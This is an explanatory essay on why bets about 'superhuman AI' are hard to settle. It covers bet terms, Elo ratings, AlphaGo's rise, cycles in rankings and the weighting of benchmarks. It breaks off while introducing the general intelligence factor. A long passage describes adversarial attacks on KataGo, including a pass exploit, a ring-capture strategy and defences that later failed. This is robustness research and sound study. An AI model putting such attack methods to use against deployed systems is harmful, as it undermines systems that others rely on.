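# Can a ten-year bet on superhuman AI be settled? Why general intelligence is harder to measure than skill at a game

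## What does a bet on superhuman AI have to specify?

In a bet on artificial intelligence (AI), two people who disagree about the technology's future name an event and a date, and when the date comes, the one who forecast wrongly pays the other. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have made such bets in public. Some are settled by a number that a statistical office publishes. Others depend on whether machines will match or surpass human ability, and these are harder to specify because people often use the same words for that ability to mean different things.

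The example bet is invented. In December 2026 one person, the believer, bets another, the doubter, that "superhuman AI" will exist by 31 December 2036. Each stakes $1,000, and they write nothing else down.

### The parts of a bet

A complete bet has a claim, a date, stakes, and odds, which are the ratio between the stakes. It also has a resolution criterion, the written condition that determines which side has won, and an adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether events satisfy the criterion. The believer and the doubter have a claim, a date and equal stakes, but no criterion or adjudicator.

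Five people who bet on economic growth in August 2026 set much more precise terms, recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per capita (output per person after inflation) in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest figure from any quarter at least a year earlier. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the figure, so the parties will choose a neutral arbiter only if they dispute the result or if, say, the bureau abandons the series.

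The philosopher William MacAskill and two partners staked $60,000 on fast growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 against it, which makes the odds 4:1. Let *p* be the chance that the fast-growth side wins. For every dollar it stakes, that side gains four dollars with probability *p* and loses one with probability 1 − *p*, so its average gain is 4*p* − (1 − *p*). This is zero at *p* = 20%, the figure that the bettors wrote into their terms. Someone who puts the chance at 30% expects to gain 50 cents per dollar staked by backing fast growth, and someone who puts it at 10% should take the other side. The 20% is therefore the break-even point between the two sides, not necessarily any bettor's forecast. With equal stakes, as in the example bet, the break-even point is 50%.

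Bettors who do not trust each other can have a third party handle part of the bet. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk describes Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation service that takes both stakes in advance as donations, reviews the terms and resolves disagreements. A reviewer of the example bet would presumably first ask what "superhuman" means.

### What "superhuman" leaves open

"Superhuman" usually means better than the best human at a stated task. In that sense, superhuman AI has existed for decades. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists chess, Go and shogi as examples. In chess, Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. George Musser points out in his September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that pocket calculators qualify too. If a bet requires superhuman performance at only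 one task, the doubter has already lost when the bet is made.

So the believer presumably means something broader, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Definitions of both differ from author to author, so replacing "superhuman" with either term settles less than it seems to. Musser treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions: a calculator far outperforms people but is very narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A bettor has to specify both how general the AI must be and how capable.

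In November 2026, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed about whether superintelligence had arrived. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. He released the proof as some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, but he named no model and offered no specific evidence in his post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief,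 on AI* (2026). LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the exchange and adds that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold.

LeCun did not dispute the proof, but he and Musk disagreed about which tasks count. If the example bet had fallen due that Sunday, the believer would have won under a criterion of one great intellectual feat, but lost under one that included driving and housework. Restricting the bet to cognitive tasks would remove LeCun's examples. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, left physical tasks out of their wager, as Marcus explains in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Even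 this restriction may not help the believer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The bet must also specify whether an AI has to have a skill already or only be able to learn it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) defines its target as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and rejects checklists of skills because the list never ends. By that standard, an AI that cannot drive in December 2036 but would drive better than any human after a week's training is superhuman, though an adjudicator using a checklist would rule for the doubter.

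The Riemann proof also raises the question of whom an AI has to beat. According to Understanding AI, Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft without AI and showed it months earlier to other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If the draft holds up, a person reached the same theorem unaided, and "beyond any human" is the wrong description of what Claude and Alpöge did.

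The possible comparisons run from a typical adult to the whole species. Marcus and Brundage sorted their ten tasks into four that one might expect of ordinary adults, two at the level of experts, and four at the limit of the most proficient people. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that would surpass "any man, however clever", which sets the bar at the best individual. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Good and the physicist Max Tegmark, who gives as a clear case an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places superintelligence between the best individual and all of humanity, at systems more capable than large organisations of humans. If in 2036 one AI does better research than any living scientist, but a well-run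 institute of several thousand people still achieves more than the AI, the believer wins on Good's wording and loses on that of Genewein and colleagues.

*How reliably* the AI has to win matters most where opponents can study it. According to a LessWrong discussion, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar beat the then top player, Serral, in a best-of-five match, yet people who used tactics designed against AI could reliably defeat it. A forum thread is weak evidence about StarCraft, but the difference between winning on average and holding up against every opponent does not depend on the details of that case. One participant imagines an AI that beats some opponent 95% of the time, where the best human manages 90%. It looks superhuman on average, but if the remaining 5% consists of positions that an opponent can steer the game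 into, it will lose to anyone who knows how to reach them. The believer would win a bet about average results in ordinary play but lose one that required the AI to hold up against every opponent. The same participant suggests reporting two players instead of a single verdict, namely the highest-ranked player whom the AI beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked player who beats the AI more than 60% of the time. If the second player is weak, the AI has a vulnerability that its average result hides.

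Outside games, reliability is specified as an error rate. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, included the condition that Tesla's self-driving software make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Another condition required a robot to wash dishes and put them away without breaking any, in less than 120% of the average human time. Without the time limit, a robot that took all night to do one sink of dishes would meet the condition.

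Finally, the bet has to specify how much *time, money and help* the AI may use. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Its tasks are unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which took the benchmark in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the software around a model in a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions) and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. If a bet's criterion had been only "90% on ARC-AGI-3", each side could have cited an official score as proof that it had won.

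Human help is harder to measure than software. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge described months of joint work on the Riemann proof, credited Claude with a specific idea about how long to make one chain of steps, admitted that he had limited mastery of some of the mathematics, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This counts as an AI achievement if the criterion allows a human partner, but not if it requires the AI to work alone, however little the partner contributed at the end. A price limit also goes out of date quickly. If the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold each year, which Genewein and colleagues call a conservative assumption, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

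A single definition can close all four gaps. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a preprint, requires a superintelligence to beat teams of human experts (or the best existing automated systems) in every family of tasks on a fixed list, by a statistically significant margin and under the same price caps. It must also show sustained self-improvement. The margin for a family of *n* tasks is the AI's average lead divided by its standard error, *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the lead from task to task. The preprint suggests 2 as the threshold. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the AI needs an average lead of 2 points over 100 tasks, but only 0.2 points over 10,000. The test therefore requires only a detectable lead, which is probably less than the believer had in mind. Because the margin is an average, an AI with AlphaStar's weakness could also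 pass.

### Two ways a bet can fail

Even a bet with every part in place can end without a result that both sides accept if nobody can tell whether events satisfied the criterion. The example bet, as it stands, will almost certainly end this way. So would a bet on the AGI claims of September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him personally it was there, but AGI Society notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. More carefully worded criteria can have the same problem. Barnett and Besiroglu's offer included an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on condition that the questions had clearly not been in its training data, but outsiders may be unable to check that condition.

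If a first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the growth bettors wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions do not reopen a settled bet.

A bet can also fail when events clearly satisfy the criterion but the loser objects, with some justification, that it missed the point. This happens because most criteria use a measurable proxy for what the bettors care about. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives several examples. Chess was once a proxy for reasoning, until search programs played it well without any general ability to reason. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and factual reliability that practising law requires. A bet on when a computer would first write a published book would have been settled in 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* appeared. The book was 120 pages of near-nonsense by a program called Racter,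 and it interested people only because a program had written it.

Bettors can foresee this problem and still fail to prevent it. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) used company revenues as their proxy for a crash. One measure was whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a one-in-four chance of winning. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, and most of that was for events unrelated to a crash, such as fraud or internal turmoil at a single company.

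A bet can't rely on official language to define superhuman AI either. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. The order applies the new term to the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, so a bet on "superintelligence, as the US government defines it" would already be won. The term may also spread to company filings. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make it mandatory, though a binding rule could face legal challenges, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

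The growth bet is precise, but it could also pay the wrong side. Its criterion doesn't test whether AI caused the growth, so the fast-growth side would win if a boom came from some other source. AI might also become extremely capable but have little effect on the statistics before the deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives about a 50% chance that AI *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only a 50% chance that it *does* even half of them within ten years of reaching that point. If the believer and the doubter chose employment as their proxy, the believer could be right about AI's capabilities in 2034 and still owe $1,000 in 2036.

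Precautions against one kind of failure tend to invite the other. *Second Thoughts* looks for milestones that are clear, close to the real question, tied to real impact and safe from flukes, and concludes that only two of the listed proposals seem to pass, acing the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house. Marcus and Brundage kept a list of concrete tasks but also left their judges free to rule on how general a successful system is. That guards against a win by a narrow system, but it makes part of the outcome depend on their opinion, which the losing side can contest. The conflict is mildest in board games because players care about winning and anyone can count the wins.

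## Why can a ladder show that a Go program is better than every human?

The believer and the doubter would have had much less to argue about if they had bet on Go instead of "superhuman AI". In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Clubs, servers and professional associations keep ladders, which rank players by their results against one another. A program doesn't have to play everyone, because if it reliably beats the people at the top of a ladder, it seems to be better than everyone below them as well. This assumes that skill is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The assumption holds well enough in Go to date when programs overtook people, but researchers have found a striking exception.

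### From wins to ratings

Most ladders give each player a rating, a number that summarises past wins and losses and predicts the result of the next game. The best-known system is Arpad Elo's, which chess players adopted. If player A has the rating *R*a and player B has the rating *R*b, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction.

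After each game, both ratings change. A's new rating is *R*a + *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score and *K* sets the step size (Elo used 16 or 32). If *K* is 32 and a player rated 2,000 meets one rated 2,200, the weaker player's expected score is 0.24, so they gain 24 points for a win and lose only 8 for a defeat. An upset changes the ratings a lot because it is evidence that they were wrong. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that the ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total, but the prediction for any particular opponent can still be badly wrong.

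Elo's formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength, here 10^(*R*/400), and sets A's chance of beating B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The odds between two players are therefore the ratio of their strengths, and odds multiply along a chain of players. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same to C, then A should beat C nine times for every loss, even if A and C have never met. This lets a ladder compare players from different countries or decades, and place a program above people it has never played.

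Strengths and ratings give the same predictions, but if a program gains 50 rating points a year, its rating rises in a straight line while its strength grows exponentially. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes this point about chess in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. So "twice as good at Go" has no fixed meaning, but "better than the best human" does, because both scales put the players in the same order.

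### How AlphaGo passed the best players

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the first win by a program over a professional on the full-sized board, which people had expected to take at least another decade. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. The next version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals in January 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that Master also beat the world number one, Ke Jie.

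AlphaGo Zero, the subject of that announcement, learned only by playing against itself and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, matched it against AlphaGo Master for 100 games, with two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero won 89. To turn that into a rating difference, one solves Elo's formula for the gap:

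Ra − Rb = 400 × log10(89/11) = 400 × 0.908 ≈ 363 points

With a hundred games, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 81% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of between 255 and 470 points. DeepMind's published ratings, which come from a separate tournament at five seconds per move, are 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master. The difference of 327 points falls within that range.

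Very lopsided results are harder to convert into a rating gap. After three days of training, an earlier AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. No finite gap fits that score best, because a larger one always fits better. A ladder avoids this problem by chaining together results against opponents of intermediate strength. The final AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above the Lee Sedol version, which implies one loss in about 4,100 games, although nobody played that many to check.

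The chain of games also has to include human players. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their rating calculation because ratings based only on games between programs came out "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Ken Regan's *Truth From Zero?* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. That estimate depends on a handful of games with people and a long series of games between programs, so it could easily be off by hundreds of points.

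Showing that the program is *better* than every human takes far less evidence. If the games are treated as independent, sixty straight wins put AlphaGo Master's win rate against the professionals it faced above 95%, with 95% confidence. That win rate corresponds to a lead of roughly 500 rating points. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reaches the same conclusion about AlphaGo Zero from an even weaker premise. If the version that played Ke Jie would have beaten him in more than 11% of games, and AlphaGo Zero beats that version 89% of the time, then AlphaGo Zero should beat Ke Jie more than half the time. This conclusion comes from multiplying the odds, so it depends on the Bradley–Terry model being accurate.

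### Ranks and handicap stones

Go players also have an older scale. Beginners start at around 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. The amateur dan ranks come next, rising from 1 to about 7. Professionals have a separate series that goes up to 9 dan.

Among amateurs, one rank traditionally corresponds to one handicap stone. If a 5 kyu plays a 1 kyu, the weaker player starts with four stones on the board, which should make the game roughly even. The number of stones measures the gap in skill without relying on anyone's rating. Handicaps also help when results are so lopsided that Elo's formula fails, because testers can add stones until the weaker side wins half the time instead of playing thousands of even games to find a rare loss. However, converting stones into Elo points is unreliable, and Grace notes that the ranks seem to be closer together near the top.

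Handicaps are an imperfect measure of a program's strength. In a forum discussion titled *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, one participant recalls that the open-source program Leela Zero crushed a professional, Haylee, in even games and at two stones, but lost easily at three because its moves became silly. This is one person's recollection, but the explanation is plausible because a program that has learned from even games has little experience of starting far behind. A handicap may therefore measure that inexperience as well as the program's strength.

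### Why the scale continues above the best human

A ladder can rank a program above every person only because Go meets several conditions. First, the players agree on the rules beforehand. DeepMind's 100-game match used Chinese rules and gave White 7.5 points for moving second, with the half point ruling out a tie. The players must also agree on equipment and time. When DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish in 2017, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, critics complained that Stockfish had played without its opening book, with a fixed minute per move and with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions.

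Scoring a game of Go doesn't require an expert judge. Someone who can't follow the moves can still count territory, and the count doesn't depend on how good the moves looked. This matters most when a player is better than everyone who might assess it. DeepMind trained one network to imitate human players and another, with the same architecture, by self-play. On a collection of professional games, the imitator predicted 54.3% of the moves and the self-taught network 49.0%. A panel that graded the networks by their agreement with experts would have preferred the imitator, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. AlphaGo Zero also came to favour corner sequences that professionals had not known, which a panel might have marked down too.

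Everyone on the ladder performs the same task, so nobody has to decide how many points of chess equal a point of Go. The test also gets harder as the players improve. An exam has a maximum mark, so it can't show which of two candidates is better if both reach it. In Go the test is the opponent, and a program can always play another program of about its own strength. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, each new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. A series of such steps can continue well past Ke Jie's level, and each step is small enough to measure.

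### A rating depends on the pool

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) defines a rating as a measure of a player's skill relative to others in a given pool. The same chess program can therefore have different ratings in different pools. In late 2017 the organisers of the TCEC computer championship rated the latest Stockfish at 3,226, while a version of it was rated above 3,400 on another list, CCRL.

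The mix of players in a pool can change who comes first, whereas a different zero point would not. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that anyone can inflate a player's rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. For example, if one player always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors, all three have the same rating. If a second scissors player joins and every pair plays equally often, the ratings at which predicted and actual wins agree put rock 92 points above scissors and 184 above paper, although paper still beats rock every time. With ten scissors players, rock leads paper by 768 points.

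Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy they call Nash averaging. It treats the table of results as a game in which each side chooses a player. It finds the mixture of choices that no opponent can exploit, then rates every player by their expected result against that mixture. Ten identical scissors players then share the weight that one had before, and the three types tie again. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is defined only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and offers a more general method that is also unaffected by copies.

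### Cycles, in theory and in Go

Real Go programs have also formed cycles, though less extreme ones than rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at three programs: a version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning; a version that relied on its policy network, which proposes moves; and an older program, Zen. The first usually beat the second, the second always beat Zen, and Zen usually beat the first. Elo's formula cannot represent this cycle and gives the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The multidimensional version in the last column gives each player a rating and two more numbers that roughly describe its style.

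| Pairing | Observed | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo beats policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives each player a single rating, and these ratings can reproduce all the win rates if and only if, for every three players A, B and C, the logarithms of the odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A sum to zero. This condition is strict, and players can still have a consistent order when it fails. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are mostly transitive but not additive, meaning that the better player tends to win but the size of the advantage doesn't add up along a chain of players. Cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, also occur in video games such as StarCraft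 II and Dota 2.

How common cycles are may depend on how well the players play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of cycles at that level. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, very wide in the middle, and narrow again at the highest levels, where differences in style matter less and less. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, players use their early moves, on one half of the board, to identify themselves to each other while both sides can still win. Each then plays to win or lose according to a table of results, which can be chosen freely. People don't play this way in real games, so the theorem is weak evidence about strong players. The evidence for the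 narrow top is empirical and comes from nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same shape in chess when it treats each band of ratings as one strategy.

If the top really is narrow, cycles don't seriously threaten the claim about AlphaGo. The programs in the table were partial versions of AlphaGo and a much older rival, whereas Ke Jie and AlphaGo Zero are near the top.

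### The ceiling

Ratings have a ceiling because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten's Princeton CITP post explains how to estimate that ceiling without a perfect player to test against. If a chess player makes a wrong move 1% of the time and a game takes 50 moves, the player makes one error every two games on average. In about half of the games, then, the player makes no errors and scores as well as a perfect opponent, earning half the points. If the player loses all the other games, the total score is 25%, which by Elo's formula means the player is about 190 points weaker than the perfect opponent. A low enough error rate therefore limits how much better anyone else can be.

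Regan estimates that the rating ceiling in chess is around 3,500 to 3,600. He reasons that a slightly randomised version of a champion program should score 10 to 15% against any strategy. From a rating of 3,226, that puts the limit between about 3,530 and 3,610. Peter Gerdes, commenting on the post, objects that perfect play doesn't necessarily earn the highest possible rating. A perfect player only preserves the best achievable result, whereas a player who wanted rating points would steer imperfect opponents into positions where they make mistakes. Regan replies that the randomisation is meant to account for such steering, though he presents the 10 to 15% figure as a postulate that a strong enough program could refute.

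A game's ceiling limits how far a program can get ahead of the best humans, so leads in different games aren't directly comparable. In 2017 AlphaZero was less than 700 points ahead of the best humans in chess but over 1,500 ahead in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The larger lead doesn't show that it had mastered shogi more completely, because chess may leave less room above the human champion. Draws are common in chess, and a player who can hold a draw against a much better opponent loses few points. In noughts and crosses, a careful child already plays perfectly, so no program can be superhuman.

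In Go, the room for improvement over the best humans is probably larger, but nobody knows by how much. Before AlphaGo, some professionals reportedly thought that the best humans would need no more than four handicap stones against perfect play. There are about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for a program to work out the perfect move in each. Any real program therefore has weaknesses, however high its rating, but they matter in practice only if an opponent can find them.

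### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. Without search, the KataGo network they attacked was comparable to a top-100 European player, and they estimated that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

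Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary began with random moves and first faced old, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones as it began winning. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not inspect its internal numbers. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

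The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It claimed one corner, scattered a few stones through KataGo's territory, and got KataGo to pass when passing lost the game. Human players would probably have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. But KataGo had trained under computer rules that score the board as it stands, which put the adversary ahead. Because this could be called a trick with the scoring rules instead of a weakness at Go, the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

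The researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training budget, and it exposed a failure at Go itself. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the standard version with 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

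Human amateurs beat the adversary, even though it wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo and KataGo beats the amateurs. Taken alone, that win rate would put the adversary more than 600 rating points above KataGo, and therefore far above any human champion.

Wang and colleagues present this as a problem for the idea that cycles fade among strong players. The adversary is weak by any ordinary standard, so the best conventional players may still have a consistent ranking. But Czarnecki and colleagues also give a strict definition of layers, in which everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. Players who form a cycle must then share a layer, so KataGo would share one with the amateur.

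People could learn the attack as well. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played on a public server without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unaffiliated with the team. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The weakness is probably not peculiar to KataGo. Other players have used the method against several of the leading programs. The original AlphaGo programs were never public, so nobody could test them this way, but Wang and colleagues cite a separate group that attacked a replica of their successor, AlphaZero, and won 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits.

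### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The old adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 at only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. They built two themselves, and the third was the special training that KataGo's developers had continued. A new adversary won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, at 512 visits, using a trick unrelated to the ring attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This trick worked less well when KataGo searched more. The ring attack held up better, and a variant of it won 56% of games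 against a network from May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

The next defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo trained against each one. KataGo soon beat the previous round's adversary more than 95% of the time. But a new adversary that had not trained in the intermediate rounds won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits (search steps) per move, and training it took less than 5% as much computation as the defence. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had helped. The adversary from the last round still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

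They also tested whether the type of neural network was to blame. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that spans much of the board. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and brought it to about the level of the best humans. An adversary still beat it in 78% of games, again with a ring. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

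Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against any one fixed attack but much harder to defend against an attacker who can respond to the defence. Every defence they tried eventually failed, although the attacks began to require more compute. Humans could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

A Go program that beats every champion but loses to a trained amateur is superhuman in one sense but not in another, and the people closest to the experiments now qualify the word. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, who worked on both sets of attacks, says that his team has begun to write "typically superhuman". David Wu, who created KataGo, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Tseng and colleagues cite a LessWrong post with the stronger claim in its title that there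 are probably no superhuman Go programs.

The first argument for "yes" is that another program discovered the weakness, using millions of practice positions and access to KataGo's network. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it as a sparring partner and to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before. A person who wins with the method is partly playing a computer's idea, and the method is useless against people. If "better at Go" means knowing which moves are good in the positions that normally arise, KataGo is far better than any human.

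But winning at Go has always meant beating the opponent in front of you, who is free to prepare. Champions study each other's games for weaknesses, and their wins still count. A human who lost a large group in this way would probably not lose it again the next day, whereas a program that is no longer being trained will keep making the same mistake. Whether a program is better "on average" also depends on its opponents. Before the attack was published, KataGo would have beaten almost any human in almost any game. Afterwards, the same network, with the same rating, could lose most of its games to people who had studied the method.

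The second argument seems stronger for a bet, because the losing side has money at stake and so a reason to look for weaknesses. The terms of a Go bet would therefore have to state whether the program is frozen and how long the human may study it before the match. If the human were allowed no preparation, the believer would have won by 2017. If the terms allowed a year's access to a copy of the program and the records of the adversary's games, the doubter could quite possibly have found someone to beat KataGo in 2024.

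## Why is there no such ladder for general intelligence?

A Go player needs several abilities, such as choosing an opening, calculating a fight and counting the endgame, but nobody has to decide how much each should count, because they all affect who wins. General intelligence has no such single result. An AI system and a person can both take tests in mathematics, writing and many other subjects, but somebody has to choose which tests to include and how much each contributes to the total. No set rules determine these choices, and different reasonable choices can put different systems first.

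### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose that two systems, A and B, take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| System | Mathematics | Writing | Learning new video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 |

If the tests count equally, B leads by 66.7 to 59.7. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, writing for 30% and video games for 10%, A leads by 79.4 to 69.0. A much smaller shift from equal weights also puts A ahead. If writing stays at a third of the total, A leads once mathematics counts for more than about 43%, which leaves less than about 23% for video games. Someone who judges each system by its worst result would prefer B, by 60 to 20.

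Each of these choices is reasonable. A company has good reason to prefer A if it needs proofs, or B if it keeps giving its systems unfamiliar work. But if A were the best AI of 2036 and B a very able person, the believer and the doubter could each use a defensible formula to claim they had won the bet.

Weights can also arise without anyone choosing them. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all questions, a gain of one percentage point in law therefore offsets a loss of almost six in chemistry, although there is no reason to think that law is the better indicator of general intelligence.

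If one side leads on every test, the weights don't matter, because every weighting gives the same order. But this condition is much harder to meet, and it still leaves open which tests to include. A would fail it because of video games alone, and the believer could fairly ask why video games were on the list.

### The general factor

Psychologists faced the same problem in measuring human intelligence and found a partial workaround. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that performance on all the tests depends partly on a latent trait, an ability that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from performance on many tasks. He called it *g*, for general intelligence.

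*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. To extract a general factor, a statistician calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, then finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. The correlations determine the weights, so nobody has to choose them. If twelve tests all correlate at 0.45, the best total captures (1 + 11 × 0.45)/12, or about 50%, of the variation.

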